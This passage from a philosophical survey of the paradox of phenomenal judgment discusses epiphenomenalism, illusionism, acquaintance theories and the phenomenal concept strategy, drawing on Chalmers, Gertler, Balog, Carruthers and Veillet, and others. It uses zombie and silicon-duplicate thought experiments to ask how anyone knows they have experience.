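Yetter-Chappell defends epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no effects. She thinks the paradox combines a dualist view of experience with a physicalist view of the person who has it. It assumes that the thinker is a physical creature whose beliefs are brain states, and the supposed problem is that nonphysical experiences never affect either. In her view, a dualist should instead say that the thinker consists at least partly of experiences, and that the brain generates the thinker. When this thinker notices an itch, the itch is part of the noticing and doesn't need to cause it.

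This view rejects step 3 of the argument. The duplicate has the brain activity that underlies belief in a person, but it has no beliefs because there is no thinker to have them. Macpherson accepted that zombies could make pseudo-judgments about their experience, but Yetter-Chappell holds that they have no beliefs about anything. She also denies that the person's mechanism is the same as the duplicate's, since the person's belief depends partly on laws that generate experience, and the duplicate's world has no such laws.

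The philosopher Robert Kirk argues that epiphenomenalists cannot explain how anyone is in touch with their own experiences. He imagines that each person's brain also produces tiny electrical currents, which mirror its activity but have no effect on it. Nobody would know anything about these currents. Epiphenomenal experiences also mirror the brain's activity without affecting it, so Kirk asks why people should know any more about them than about the currents.

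Yetter-Chappell answers that an experience is always someone's, which makes it part of a subject, while nothing in the nature of the currents makes them part of anyone. One could define an object made up of a person's mind and the currents, but it would no more be aware of the currents than an object made up of the mind and the Eiffel Tower would be aware of the tower.

This is a good answer to Kirk if one already accepts Yetter-Chappell's view of the thinker. But if thoughts have no physical effects, thinking that the tea is ready never causes anyone to say so; the brain produces both the thought and the words. Yetter-Chappell accepts this, and adds that conversation still works because the words cause the listener's brain to produce a matching thought. Yudkowsky's complaint, however, was about whatever does the talking and writing, and on her account that is still not the conscious thinker.

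She aims to show that epiphenomenalism is consistent by its own standards, and she largely succeeds. She gives less help to someone who is unsure whether they are a thinker of this kind. She can say that only a thinker could really be unsure, but the brain of a physical duplicate would go through the same steps and produce the same reply.

### The illusionist conclusion

The physical explanation of these judgments may be fairly simple. Chalmers imagines a machine that can see, reason and report on what it sees, but has no information about its own circuits. If someone asked how it knew that there was a red tricycle in front of it, it would more likely say that it just saw the tricycle, and that the tricycle just looked red, than that sensors 78 to 84 were active. If it was reflective, it might begin to wonder why red looks the way it does. Its designers could explain all this without knowing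 whether it had any experience.

Illusionists, including Frankish and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, conclude that experience does not exist and only seems to. Chalmers thinks their best argument is a debunking argument, similar to one that atheists use. If insecurity, social needs and plausible but faulty reasoning explain why people believe in gods, whether or not there are any, then the popularity of the belief is no evidence for gods. If brain processes likewise explain why people believe they have experience, whether or not they have it, then this belief seems unjustified too, and it is simpler to suppose that there is no experience. Some critics say that illusionism contradicts itself, since an illusion is already an experience. Illusionists can reply that "seems" refers only to how people are disposed to judge. They can also explain why nearly everyone finds their view incredible,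 since people whose brains misrepresented their own states in this way would be bound to reject it. Chalmers rejects illusionism but says he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist.

Maung (2023), in *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism*, replies that the argument challenges the justification of the judgment, not the existence of experience. Explaining why someone believes something does not show that it is false. A thirsty traveler in a desert may believe out of wishful thinking that there is water ahead and still be right. Maung also points out that a newborn baby can have experiences before it can make any judgments about them, so the question whether it has experience remains even though there is no judgment to explain away.

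Maung is right that a debunking argument cannot show on its own that experience does not exist. But a careful illusionist can use it just to remove the justification for believing in experience, and then argue from simplicity that there is none. Losing the justification is already a problem for someone who wants to know how they know they have experience, because a true belief may not be knowledge. The traveler in the desert is right that there is water but doesn't know it. Maung agrees that this problem remains and tries to solve it by appealing to acquaintance.

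Chalmers objects to the comparison with gods. People arguably believed in gods to explain things such as the order in nature, and no longer need them if something else explains that order. Pain is itself one of the things that need explaining, rather than a theory someone arrived at to explain something else. In the later paper, Chalmers argues that people sometimes feel pain, that nobody would if illusionism were true, and that illusionism is therefore false. An illusionist will say that their theory predicts this response. Chalmers answers that his evidence is the pain, not his conviction that he feels it.

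This brings back the disagreement about whether a person's evidence includes their experiences or only their judgments. If it includes the pain, illusionism is false, however well someone explains the judgment. Chalmers thinks his side is stronger but concedes that neither side yet has a fully satisfactory reply to the other.

### Why the physical duplicate is such a hard case

A physical duplicate is by definition physically identical to the person, so no scan or dissection could find anything in the person that the duplicate lacks. The man in Shoemaker's example had a brain scan unlike everyone else's, a difference that a theorist might think important. No reply can appeal to such a difference between a person and a physical duplicate.

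If the physical world is causally closed and experience lies outside it, the causes of the judgment don't differ between a person and their duplicate either. Russell's idea allows a causal difference, but only one that physics cannot detect. The same brain mechanism also produces the judgment in both, so a person who claims to have used a better method can only point to the experience itself. Yetter-Chappell adds a difference in the laws that produce experience, but this will not persuade a sceptic who doubts that there is any experience to produce. A living brain and a computer simulating it, by contrast, have many physical differences, and one could at least ask whether any of them affects how the judgment comes about.

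## Direct acquaintance with experience as the answer

If a pain can be evidence just by occurring in someone who attends to it, then a person has evidence that their unconscious duplicate lacks. Philosophers who believe this usually explain it by acquaintance, a term from Bertrand Russell. In *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* (1912), Russell wrote that we are acquainted with something if we are directly aware of it, without inferring it or relying on any truth about it. He thought a person looking at a table is acquainted with the brown color and hardness they experience. They know the table only by description, as the physical object that causes those experiences. They can doubt that the table exists, since something else might be causing the experiences, but Russell thought they could not doubt the color as they see it.

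Russell also thought that something a person is acquainted with can be a component of their judgment. Most people can think of Bismarck only under a description, such as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire." If people are acquainted with themselves, which Russell considered probable, Bismarck could make a judgment that contained Bismarck himself. Later acquaintance theorists make a similar claim about pain. A doctor may think of a patient's pain as whatever is making the patient groan, but the patient can make a judgment that contains the pain itself.

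The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description* compares acquaintance to kicking, because nobody can kick something that isn't there. People can, however, believe in things that don't exist. Acquaintance also differs from receiving a signal. Someone who hears the doorbell learns that there is a visitor, because visitors press the button, but a short circuit could make the same sound. If a pain affected a person's judgment only through such a signal, something other than a pain could send it, as happens in an unconscious functional duplicate. Acquaintance theorists think that people are instead aware of the pain itself, and that this awareness could not occur without the pain.

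This awareness is not yet knowledge that one is in pain. Suppose someone sees a ten-sided figure and guesses, without counting, that it has ten sides. They may be acquainted with what makes the guess true and still not know that it is true. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, likewise separates having an experience from the cognitive state of being aware of it and knowing what it is like. A sceptic can ask whether something like that cognitive state could occur without the experience. An acquaintance theorist therefore has to explain how the experience becomes part of the judgment that one is having it.

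### How an experience becomes part of a judgment

Chalmers's explanation in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* starts from a story by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows all the physical facts about color vision but has only ever seen in black and white. When she first sees a ripe tomato, she can think about the quality of her new experience in several ways. She can think of it as the quality that red things usually cause in people, but she could already do that in her black-and-white room. She can also think of it as "this quality, whatever it is." But she learns what the quality is like, and to think about that she needs a concept she forms by attending to the experience. Chalmers calls this a direct phenomenal concept, and he argues that the experience is partly what makes it the concept it is. If Mary had a physical duplicate who experienced green where she experiences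 red, the duplicate would form a different concept.

Suppose you attend to a red patch and judge "I am having this." Attending to the quality picks it out, much as pointing would, and also gives you a direct concept of it. The concept has no public word, so call it R. Your judgment is then "this is R," and both "this" and "R" come from the same act of attention to the same experience. Chalmers pictures the concept as having a slot that the experience fills. If the light changes and the patch starts to look orange, orange fills the slot, and the judgment changes with it and stays true. The judgment is more informative than "this is this" because it rules out that you are having a green experience, or none.

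Your unconscious duplicate would look at the same patch and go through the same steps, but it would have no experience to fill the slot. Chalmers thinks that its concept would have no content, and that its judgment would be false or, more plausibly, would not be about anything. He therefore denies that you and your duplicate formed the same belief in the same way, which the argument from a shared mechanism requires. He gives a similar answer to Shoemaker's causal theory of knowledge, arguing that an experience is tied even more closely to a judgment by being part of it than by causing it. Maung, who defends acquaintance in *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism*, compares the judgment to a sentence that contains the phrase it quotes.

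According to Chalmers, the person's acquaintance with the quality justifies the judgment. He compares this with inference. For a conclusion inferred from a belief to be justified, it must fit the belief, the belief must cause it, and the belief must itself be justified. With the red patch, the concept matches the quality, the quality is part of the judgment, and the person is acquainted with the quality. Nobody can be justified or unjustified in having an experience, so acquaintance takes the place of the starting belief's justification. A person can still lose this justification, for instance by being so confused that they accept both the judgment and its denial.

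### Which judgments cannot be false

Chalmers calls a judgment like the one about the patch a direct phenomenal belief and claims that it cannot be false. This follows from his definition, so the substantial claim is that people make such judgments at all. Most judgments about experience are not like this. Someone who expects a burn but touches something cold may think for a moment that it feels hot, misapplying a concept they already had to a new experience. The ordinary judgments "I am in pain" and "I am having a red experience" also use existing concepts, so they can be wrong too. People can also wrongly judge that they are *not* having some experience.

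Someone can even be wrong about whether they have made a direct judgment. Chalmers imagines Nancy, who looks at a red square and tries to single out its exact shade without noticing that the left side is a slightly different red from the right. She has no direct concept because there is no single shade to pick out, though she may be convinced that she has one.

The judgment "I have experience" can in principle be false as well, because it uses a general and lasting concept of experience. Chalmers derives it in steps. A person seeing the red patch knows "this is R." Anyone who has the concept R can work out by reflection that R is a quality of experience, and so conclude that there is an experience. Concluding that the experience is theirs takes a further step. The eighteenth-century physicist Georg Lichtenberg made this objection to Descartes, saying that Descartes was entitled to "there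 is thought" but not to "I think." This further step matters less here, because someone who knows that there is an experience like this has already found something that no unconscious duplicate could find. The step from R to experience is harder to defend against an illusionist, who will say that R only seems to be a quality of experience.

### Gertler's more cautious version

In *Renewed Acquaintance*, Gertler claims that some introspective knowledge consists of judgments with three features. The judgment is tied directly, and not just causally, to what makes it true. Its justification depends only on the person's conscious states at the time. It is also better justified than any judgment from observation that lacks these features. In her example, a person attends to the sensation of a gentle pinch and judges that this property is present in them now. Because she claims this only of some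 judgments, she can admit that people often misjudge their experiences.

Gertler and Chalmers disagree about attention. In a 2001 paper, Gertler explained attending to an experience by saying that the experience is embedded in another mental state. Chalmers reverses the order and holds that the experience becomes part of the judgment because the person attends to it. Gertler also says more about how people misjudge their experiences. What someone is inclined to believe about an experience can differ from how it feels. In an example she takes from Shoemaker, a blindfolded student joining a fraternity expects a razor to cut his throat. When someone holds an icicle against it, he cries out, apparently believing that he is in pain. Schwitzgebel had objected that philosophers move too easily from how an experience feels to what the person believes about it.

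Gertler answers that how an experience feels and what the person is inclined to believe about it sometimes coincide, because the feeling itself constitutes the content of that inclination. To achieve this, she recommends dropping every assumption about what caused the sensation or how to classify it, until the person believes only what the feeling supports. When she tries this with a pinch, she finds it nearly impossible to doubt that her experience has the quality it seems to have.

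This is good advice for the frightened student, but a functional duplicate could follow it just as carefully and would find its own judgment just as hard to doubt. Gertler's argument that these judgments are especially well justified has a similar limitation. If you learn that a drug may have caused your experience of a table, you should doubt that the table is there, but you can still be sure you feel a pinching sensation after learning that a mad scientist caused it. She is right about this, but a sceptic who brings up duplicates is asking whether there is a feeling at all, not what caused it.

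Ernest Sosa holds that part of having the concept of a pinching sensation is being able to tell pinches from other sensations, such as tickles. A functional duplicate can do this too, so it would have at least this part of the concept. Gertler thinks Sosa has the explanation backward, and that people can recognize pinches because they know what pinches feel like. She can then deny that the duplicate has the concept, but something else must explain why it sorts sensations as well as a person does. So people can't use this skill as evidence that they know what the sensations feel like.

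### The duplicate's claim to be acquainted

A functional duplicate would also insist that it was acquainted with its experiences. If the acquaintance theory is true, the duplicate would be wrong, because it would have no experiences to be acquainted with. Russell and the philosopher Richard Fumerton thought that people could also be acquainted with their own acquaintance, but the duplicate would claim this about itself too.

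Chalmers does not rely on this. He thinks we can infer acquaintance because it explains why people can form concepts from their experiences that they cannot form from, say, their height. Wittgenstein imagined a man who lays his hand on his head to prove he knows his height. The man has picked out his height without learning what it is, whereas Mary does seem to learn what red is like. But Mary's unconscious duplicate would also announce that she had learned something, and an illusionist will say that the real Mary is in the same position. *The Realist Dilemma* (Beghetto, 2024) explains that illusionists can say introspection misrepresents properties that raise no special problem as qualities of experience.

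Beghetto also considers a reply based on Giustina's account of introspection. In *Introspective Knowledge by Acquaintance*, Giustina argues that direct awareness of an experience is already a kind of knowledge, distinct from knowledge *that* something is the case. If so, a person with a headache knows something that no unconscious duplicate knows, even before making any judgment. But they do not yet know *that* they have experience, which is what the sceptic asked about.

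Someone might accept the acquaintance theory and still wonder whether they are the person, who knows they have experience, or the duplicate, which only thinks it does. Chalmers raises a related worry. A true mathematical belief could not have been false, but this is little use to someone who cannot tell their true mathematical beliefs from their false ones. He suggests that direct phenomenal beliefs might be recognizable as a group, but does not settle the matter. Fumerton thinks that to be justified in believing they are in pain, a person must be acquainted with the pain, the thought that they are in pain, and the match between the two. Gertler argues that knowledge by acquaintance does not require this much. Fumerton's requirement would not help against the sceptic anyway, since the duplicate would claim to be aware of all three.

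An acquaintance theorist can say that a person with a headache is entitled to conclude from the headache that they are not an unconscious duplicate, even though the duplicate would announce the same conclusion. A sceptic may insist that being able to tell requires a test that comes out differently for the person and the duplicate. No such test exists, because a functional duplicate gives all the same answers. The acquaintance theorist can reasonably reject this requirement, since accepting it would settle the question by definition, before anyone considers what the person is aware of.

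Like the answers from safety and reliability, this answer is conditional. It implies that if someone has an experience and attends to it properly, they can know that they have it. With a headache, the main condition for acquaintance is the headache itself, whereas safety depends on how remote the possible duplicates are, which nobody can find out by attending to a headache.

### Memory and speech

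A direct phenomenal concept lasts only as long as the experience it contains. If Mary goes back to her black-and-white room, she loses her direct concept of red because she no longer has a red experience, but she may still remember what red is like. Chalmers says she then has a standing phenomenal concept. This is usually less precise than a direct one, since people find it hard to recognize an exact shade they saw earlier. He suggests that faint mental images and the ability to recognize red again may give the standing concept its content.

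Suppose a person wakes with a headache and mentions it at dinner. By then the headache has gone, so it cannot be part of the judgment. Something has to preserve the knowledge until the evening and then produce the words, which looks like the kind of causal chain that acquaintance was supposed to avoid. Chalmers answers that the physical states carrying the concept can cause one another in the usual way, and that this is enough if the content also matches. The content itself does not have to cause anything. Similarly, the name "Bismarck" still refers to a man who died in 1898, though he does nothing now to pass the name from one conversation to the next. Chalmers admits he has no good account of what makes a later concept a continuation of an earlier one, and doubts that anyone else does.

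The answer works well for someone who thinks that experiences have effects, because the headache can then help to cause the memory. It is weaker for an epiphenomenalist, who thinks that experiences have no effects. Chalmers adopts that position in the paper only to make his task as hard as possible. If the headache had no effects, the same brain processes would have produced the same memory at dinner without it. Acquaintance can justify the person's judgment that they have experience now, but for this morning's headache they have to trust that the laws connecting brains with experience held then too. Yudkowsky's difficulty also remains for speech, since acquaintance does not explain how anyone comes to mention the headache aloud.

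### Bayne's objection about certainty

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers argued that people are certain they are conscious, and that a merely reliable connection between experience and judgment could not make them certain, because one can always imagine that the connection has failed and the experience is missing. Bayne (2001), in *Chalmers on the justification of phenomenal judgments*, argues that acquaintance cannot provide certainty either. Chalmers accepts that certainty also depends on background conditions such as paying attention, since inattentive people can misjudge an experience they are acquainted with. According to Bayne, nobody can be certain that these conditions hold, so nobody can be certain of the judgment.

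In a reply on his website, Chalmers says that Bayne has misread his argument. He says certainty requires being able to rule out the possibilities in which one's judgment is false, not being certain that the judgment is justified. Suppose you have a toothache and wonder whether you are too tired to judge it well. You may be unable to rule out that your judgment is poorly justified, but you would still have the toothache if it were. Your judgment would be false only if you had no toothache, and Chalmers thinks acquaintance can rule that out, while a reliable connection cannot because it might have failed. Bayne took these points into account in the published article and still concluded that Chalmers could not sustain his claim.

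Chalmers is right that people can be certain of something without being certain that they are justified. A child can be certain that two and two make four without ever thinking about justification. But this shows only that Bayne's argument, as Chalmers describes it, does not exclude certainty. Chalmers also needs acquaintance to rule out every possibility in which the experience is absent, and in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* he offers this as a suggestion that needs more work. Someone too tired to trust their own attention might also doubt that they have ruled anything out.

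Knowledge does not usually require certainty, though, and Gertler does not claim that introspection provides it. Even if Bayne is right, people may still know by acquaintance that they have experience.

### Whether the reply has to persuade a doubter

Acquaintance explains how a person can have evidence which their unconscious duplicate lacks. But it gives someone who doubts that they have experience no reason to stop doubting. An argument from acquaintance would have to start from an experience, and the doubter does not grant that there is one.

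The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches a similar conclusion about people who say they have looked for acquaintance and cannot find it. An acquaintance theorist can't reject their position without assuming the point in dispute, but this does not show that the theory is false. Some people also say they cannot understand what philosophers mean by the self or causation, and other philosophers do not give up these notions as a result.

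Acquaintance theorists are trying to explain how people know they have experience, so they can assume that people have this knowledge, as Shoemaker and Dretske both did. The assumption would be a fault if acquaintance theorists were trying to prove that they have experience. An explanation of how someone knows something need not persuade a person who denies it. A complete account of how eyes work, for example, would not convince someone who believed that they had always been dreaming.

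A better complaint is that acquaintance explains little. Acquaintance theorists usually say that it is too basic to define, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that listing its features does not explain why it has them. Chalmers suggests that having an experience may be the same thing as being acquainted with it. If so, saying that people know about their experiences by acquaintance comes close to saying that they know about them by having them and paying attention. Dretske would probably have wanted a fuller explanation, although this one does explain why the person is better placed than the duplicate.

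### What a hardware-level theorist would need

Chalmers's account does not depend on dualism. A physicalist can accept it if they deny that anyone could deduce the facts about experience from the physical facts by reasoning alone. So a hardware-level theorist can use it too, for example by saying that an experience is a certain physical state of living neurons.

Hardware-level theorists would then have to decide what acquaintance is. The philosopher Laurence BonJour treats direct awareness as built into every conscious state, so anyone in the right physical state would already have it. Fumerton treats acquaintance as a separate relation between a person and an experience, so he can say that someone absorbed in a conversation still has a headache but is no longer acquainted with it. BonJour's view is simpler for hardware-level theorists, because Fumerton's would require them to find a physical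 basis for this relation as well as for the headache.

Even on BonJour's view, the physical state that is the experience must be part of the physical state that is the judgment. If one area of the brain had the experience and sent a signal to another area that formed the judgment, the signal would be like the doorbell, and a chip could send it instead. If integrated information theory is true, the brain activity that makes up the judgment would have to include at least some of the causal structure that makes up the experience. Brain research might show that the experience and the judgment are separate, so a hardware-level theorist who relies on acquaintance takes a risk that a dualist like Chalmers does not.

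Being part of a judgment is also not enough for a state to be known by introspection. Carbon atoms are part of every judgment a human brain makes, but nobody knows by introspection that their brain contains carbon. If biological naturalism is true, living processes are part of a person's judgments about their taxes as well as about a toothache. The theorist has to add that the physical state helps determine what the judgment is about, as the red experience does in the judgment about the patch. Replacing the state with one that had the same causal role but no feeling would then change what the person was thinking, even if they noticed no difference.

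Chalmers points out that if experiences can differ between functional duplicates, the contents of their beliefs about experience can differ too. A hardware-level theorist who uses his account therefore cannot say that a computer might have all of a person's thoughts and lack only the feelings, because a computer without the feelings would also lack the thoughts about them.

A hardware-level theorist who thinks that an experience is one physical state among many still has to explain why people are acquainted with that state and not with the carbon in their neurons. A dualist can answer that experiences are a special kind of thing, but the hardware-level theorist has to find something special about the physical state. The theorist could say that people know the state through the concept they get from being in it, and so do not recognize it as a state of neurons. But then the concept explains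 much of how people know the state, and a functional duplicate has an inner state with the same causal role as that concept.

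## Whether a duplicate's concept of experience means what ours means

If an experience is a physical state of living neurons, it does not seem like one to the person having it. Many physicalists explain this with the phenomenal concept strategy. A phenomenal concept is a concept of an experience that a person gains by having that experience, and these physicalists argue that such a concept can refer to a brain state without revealing that it is one. They accept that zombies are conceivable and that Mary learns something when she first sees red, but they deny that either fact shows experience to be more than physical. Hardware-level theorists can hope that the strategy will also explain why people know about one physical state of their neurons but not about the carbon in them.

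Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, illustrates the idea with a cramp, an example from the philosopher Brian Loar. Someone can think of the cramp as a sudden involuntary muscle contraction or, attending to how it feels, as "this thing in my leg." Both thoughts are about the same cramp. Similarly, if physicalism is true, someone can think of the *feeling* of the cramp as "this feeling" or as a pattern of electrical activity in the brain. Reasoning alone would never take them from one thought to the other, so they can always conceive of the brain activity without the feeling.

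### Concepts that contain what they refer to

Loar developed the first influential version of the strategy in 1990, comparing phenomenal concepts with the ability to recognize things by sight. *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (Chalmers 2006) gives the example of someone who can recognize a kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany. They recognize it by the visual experience it causes, which is different from the cactus. If people also recognized pain by some further property, physicalists would have to explain that property too. Loar therefore proposed that people recognize an experience by the experience itself.

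The philosopher David Papineau compared phenomenal concepts with quotation. A sentence can refer to a word by displaying it in quotation marks. In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, Papineau describes his earlier view that a thought can similarly refer to an experience by having the form "the experience: ___," with the experience itself, or an imagined copy of it, in the gap. Balog (2012), in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, holds that when someone applies the concept of pain to a pain they are having, the concept refers to pain because the pain is part of it. By contrast, it does not matter which neurons carry the concept of water, as long as they have the right causal connections with water. Chalmers's direct phenomenal concepts also contain the experiences they refer to, but Balog argues that everything in this arrangement could be physical.

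Suppose someone with a burned hand attends to the pain and thinks "I am having this." If the thought refers to the pain by containing it, it cannot be false, for the same reason that Chalmers's direct phenomenal beliefs cannot be. The thought "I am here now" cannot be false either, but a lost hiker who thinks it does not learn where they are. "I am having this" would be just as true if the thought contained some other state instead of the pain, even one that regulates blood sugar. So the thought's guaranteed truth shows that the person is in *some* state, but not that the state is an experience.

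Containing something also does not usually make a concept refer to it. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the concept of an atom is made of atoms, but that this has nothing to do with why it refers to them. Dualists can say that the concept of pain is different because we are acquainted with pain, while physicalists need to explain the difference in physical terms.

Papineau has since changed his account. After Mary has seen a red rose, she can think "I am not now having that experience, or imagining it" and be right. This would be impossible if her thought always contained the experience or a copy of it. He now compares phenomenal concepts with the stored patterns that let someone recognize a bird they have seen before in the garden. Such a concept refers to whatever it has the function of gathering information about. The new account explains how Mary's thought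 can be true, but it seems to give up the guarantee. If she can use the concept without having the experience, she could presumably think she was having it and be wrong.

### What the silicon duplicate refers to

A functional duplicate of a person, with silicon chips in place of neurons, would go into a silicon state with the causal role of pain if it burned its hand. It would form a concept of this state in the same way the person forms a concept of pain, and would think "I am having this." Philosophers disagree about what that thought would refer to.

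An unconscious duplicate's concept of experience may refer to nothing, as Chalmers says. The duplicate would then be like the inhabitants of Dry Earth, an imaginary planet that has no water but whose people are under the illusion that it does. When they say that water is refreshing, their claim is not true.

Chalmers imagines a debate between two zombies. One claims that phenomenal consciousness does not exist, and the other insists that it does and is more than a matter of function. If two people had this debate, physicalists of the kind Chalmers is discussing would agree with him that the second was right, but between zombies, it seems that the first would be right.

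Carruthers and Veillet, in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, doubt that the duplicate's concept could fail to refer to the state that prompts its use. It could fail to if the concept included a condition that it must not refer to anything physical or functional. But that condition would connect it to physical concepts, and the phenomenal concept strategy depends on there being no such connection. It could also fail to if experience is essential to what the concept means, as Chalmers believes. Carruthers and Veillet reply that he developed this view within a theory that already rejects physicalism. This reply is weaker against hardware-level theorists, who can say that experience is essential to the concept and is also a physical state of neurons.

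Carruthers and Veillet think the duplicate's concept refers to the duplicate's own state. They rely on the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. When people there say "water," they mean XYZ, and when they say that water is refreshing, they are right. Similarly, when the silicon duplicate says "I am in pain," it correctly reports its own state, ersatz pain.

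On this view, the duplicate is not making the mistake that several sceptical arguments rely on. If a person and their duplicate both reach true beliefs by the same method, the duplicate's case is no reason to think the person's belief is unreliable.

The sceptic can still ask whether their state feels like anything. That is what someone who wonders whether they have experience wants to know, and "I am having this" would be true even if the state felt like nothing. The person and the duplicate can each say "My states are experiences and yours are not," and each speaks truly in their own language. On Twin Earth this is harmless, because once everyone knows the chemistry, there is nothing more to find out about which planet has water. With the silicon state, we still seem to have to find out whether it hurts. Block makes a similar point about Martians. The liquid in their lakes is not water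 if it has a different composition, but their pain is still pain if it has a different physical basis, as long as it feels like pain.

Something has to make the neural state an experience and the silicon state not one. Reference and causal role cannot explain the difference, because the duplicate's phenomenal concept refers to the silicon state in the same way ours refers to the neural state, and both states have the same causal role. Hardware-level theorists will say the difference is in the material or the physical structure. But when we think of an experience through a phenomenal concept, we do not think of it as neural, which is why experience does not seem physical. Using the concept therefore does not show anyone that their state has the right hardware.

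In *Inconceivable Minds*, Ross (2013) rejects this interpretation of the duplicate's beliefs for another reason. If zombies had true beliefs of this kind about their own states, Ross argues, one could describe other creatures whose minds would be inconsistent with the interpretation. Ross concludes that physicalists should reconsider whether zombies are conceivable.

The person's concept and the duplicate's might also refer to the same property. A pain occurs in neurons, occurs in a living body, and has a certain causal role. Balog allows that the property a phenomenal concept refers to may be functional. If that property is the causal role, the duplicate's silicon state has it too, so the duplicate is in pain and is right about it for the same reason as the person. An unconscious functional duplicate would then be impossible, as Shoemaker concluded.

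It is unclear what would make the concept refer to the role instead of the neurons. Papineau discusses a similar question about the bird in the garden. A thought about "that" could be about one particular bird or about its species. He thinks this depends on whether the person stores information about the individual, such as that it is missing a claw, or about the species, such as that it eats seeds. People mostly store the information that pain follows injuries, fades with time and is worth avoiding, which is also true of ersatz pain. That slightly favors the causal role. But many philosophers think people were already referring to H<sub>2</sub>O when they knew only how water looked and behaved.

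Carruthers and Veillet come close to holding that the duplicate has experience. They think it most reasonable to conclude that an experience just is a perceptual state with a certain kind of content that prompts the use of phenomenal concepts. The silicon duplicate presumably has such states. If it does, and their theory is true, then those states have feeling, even though Carruthers and Veillet assume for the sake of argument that they don't.

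### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers argues that no version of the phenomenal concept strategy can succeed. Each version names some feature of phenomenal concepts, such as containing the experience, and uses it to explain what people know about experience. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Either we can conceive of a physical duplicate without the feature, or we cannot.
2. If we can, then the feature has no physical explanation.
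3. If we cannot, then a zombie would have the feature too.
4. A zombie would not know what people know about experience.
5. A feature that zombies also have cannot explain knowledge that only people have.
6. So either the feature has no physical explanation, or it does not explain what people know.

The second premise concerns a kind of explanation in which lower-level facts make clear why a higher-level fact holds. Chalmers thinks that facts about molecules explain facts about water in this way. If someone can conceive of all the physical facts without the feature, those facts have not made clear why people have it, and the feature is as puzzling as experience was. The premise does not assume that whatever is conceivable is possible.

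Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Chalmers compares people and zombies by what he calls their epistemic situation, which includes whether their beliefs are true, justified and informative. He asks what a zombie version of Mary would gain when she left her black-and-white room. She would be able to sort red things from green ones, and she could think "I am in this state now." But he sees no reason to believe she would learn anything like what Mary learns, because there is nothing it is like for her to see red.

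One could reply that Mary learns only "I am in this state now." Chalmers answers that such knowledge depends on one's point of view. Someone who does not know the time may learn something by thinking "it is now noon," but anyone who knows all the objective facts about that moment is missing nothing about it. Mary's knowledge is different, because another scientist could know every physical fact about Mary and still not know what seeing a tomato is like for her.

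Balog suggested in 1999 that a zombie might know its brain states the way imaginary people called Yogis know some of theirs. Yogis are conscious, but they can also directly recognize brain states that involve no feeling. Chalmers thinks a Yogi who entered a new state of this kind would learn only something trivial, roughly that *that* sort of state is that sort of state.

The dilemma also arises when a silicon state replaces a neural one. Chalmers asks the reader to imagine building a system that can insert one of its neural states into a thought, as Papineau's quotation account describes, and then replacing that state with a silicon one that does the same job. There is no reason to expect the system's knowledge to change, because nothing in the design gives it access to what the state is like in itself. Chalmers calls an account of this kind "thin." A "thick" account assumes from the start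 that the inserted state is an experience. The system might then know what its state is like, but the account has assumed what it needed to explain. Chalmers considers Papineau's account thin and Loar's thick.

The engineer's result is awkward for hardware-level theorists, who think that replacing neurons with silicon could remove experience. They can point to a physical difference, but they still have to explain why it should affect what the system *knows* about its state as well as what the state consists of. If they say that only neurons provide the special kind of knowledge Mary gains, one can still conceive of neurons that do not provide it.

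### Replies to the dilemma

Carruthers and Veillet reject the fourth premise. They think that Mary and her zombie twin learn the same amount, but about different things, as people on Earth and Twin Earth do when they learn about the liquid in their lakes. Chalmers objects that when people conceive of a zombie, they have in mind a creature whose inner life is much poorer than ours, not one with something just as good to know about. Carruthers and Veillet answer that a zombie's inner life *is* poorer, since nothing in it feels like anything, but that the zombie has just as much knowledge as we do.

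Carruthers and Veillet also ask what a zombie would say about zombies. Zombie Chalmers would find it conceivable that a physical duplicate of himself lacked "this," referring to one of his own states. He would insist that the duplicate's judgments, unlike his, were not based on states like this one. He has no experiences that could explain why he thinks so, but his concepts can explain it, because he cannot connect them to physical concepts by reasoning. Carruthers and Veillet infer that the real Chalmers's concepts explain why he thinks the same. They think the argument works even if the zombie's concepts refer to nothing, just as a child's concept of Santa Claus can explain why he behaves well even though Santa does not exist.

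This is a strong argument about why people find consciousness puzzling, but it makes knowing that one has experience seem harder. It attributes people's convictions about experience to something that would produce the same convictions without any experience. Carruthers and Veillet present the strategy as a defense against arguments for dualism, not as an explanation of experience itself. It does not explain how someone can tell that they are not Zombie Chalmers.

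Balog accepts much more of the dilemma. One can describe the special feature of phenomenal concepts in two ways. The first is that the thought contains a pain, with all that it is like to have one. This explains what the person knows, but no physical theory makes clear why people have such thoughts. The second is that a brain state contains another brain state, which physics can explain, but this description does not explain what the person knows. Balog argues that both descriptions may be true of a single physical fact, so the gap Chalmers has found is between descriptions, not in the world.

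Chalmers considers this kind of defense circular, because it uses phenomenal concepts to explain why phenomenal concepts are hard to explain. Balog replies that Chalmers also assumes what he needs, namely that a gap in explanation shows that something is not physical. Balog calls the result a stalemate. Each side can defend itself if it keeps its starting assumption, and the choice between them depends on which overall theory is simpler and explains more.

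Hardware-level theorists can use Balog's account to say that a person knows something about their pain that the silicon duplicate does not know about its state, because only the person's thought contains a feeling. But they can state this advantage only in terms of experience, and someone who doubts that they have experience will not grant it. Papineau gives up the advantage in his response to the dilemma. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that what distinguishes people from zombies does not affect what phenomenal concepts explain.

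### Block's harder problem

Suppose a physicalist sets these disputes aside, accepts that experience is real, and asks whether a physically different duplicate has it. Block argues that this physicalist has no rational ground for an answer either way. He calls this the harder problem of consciousness, to distinguish it from the hard problem of why a given brain state feels the way it does.

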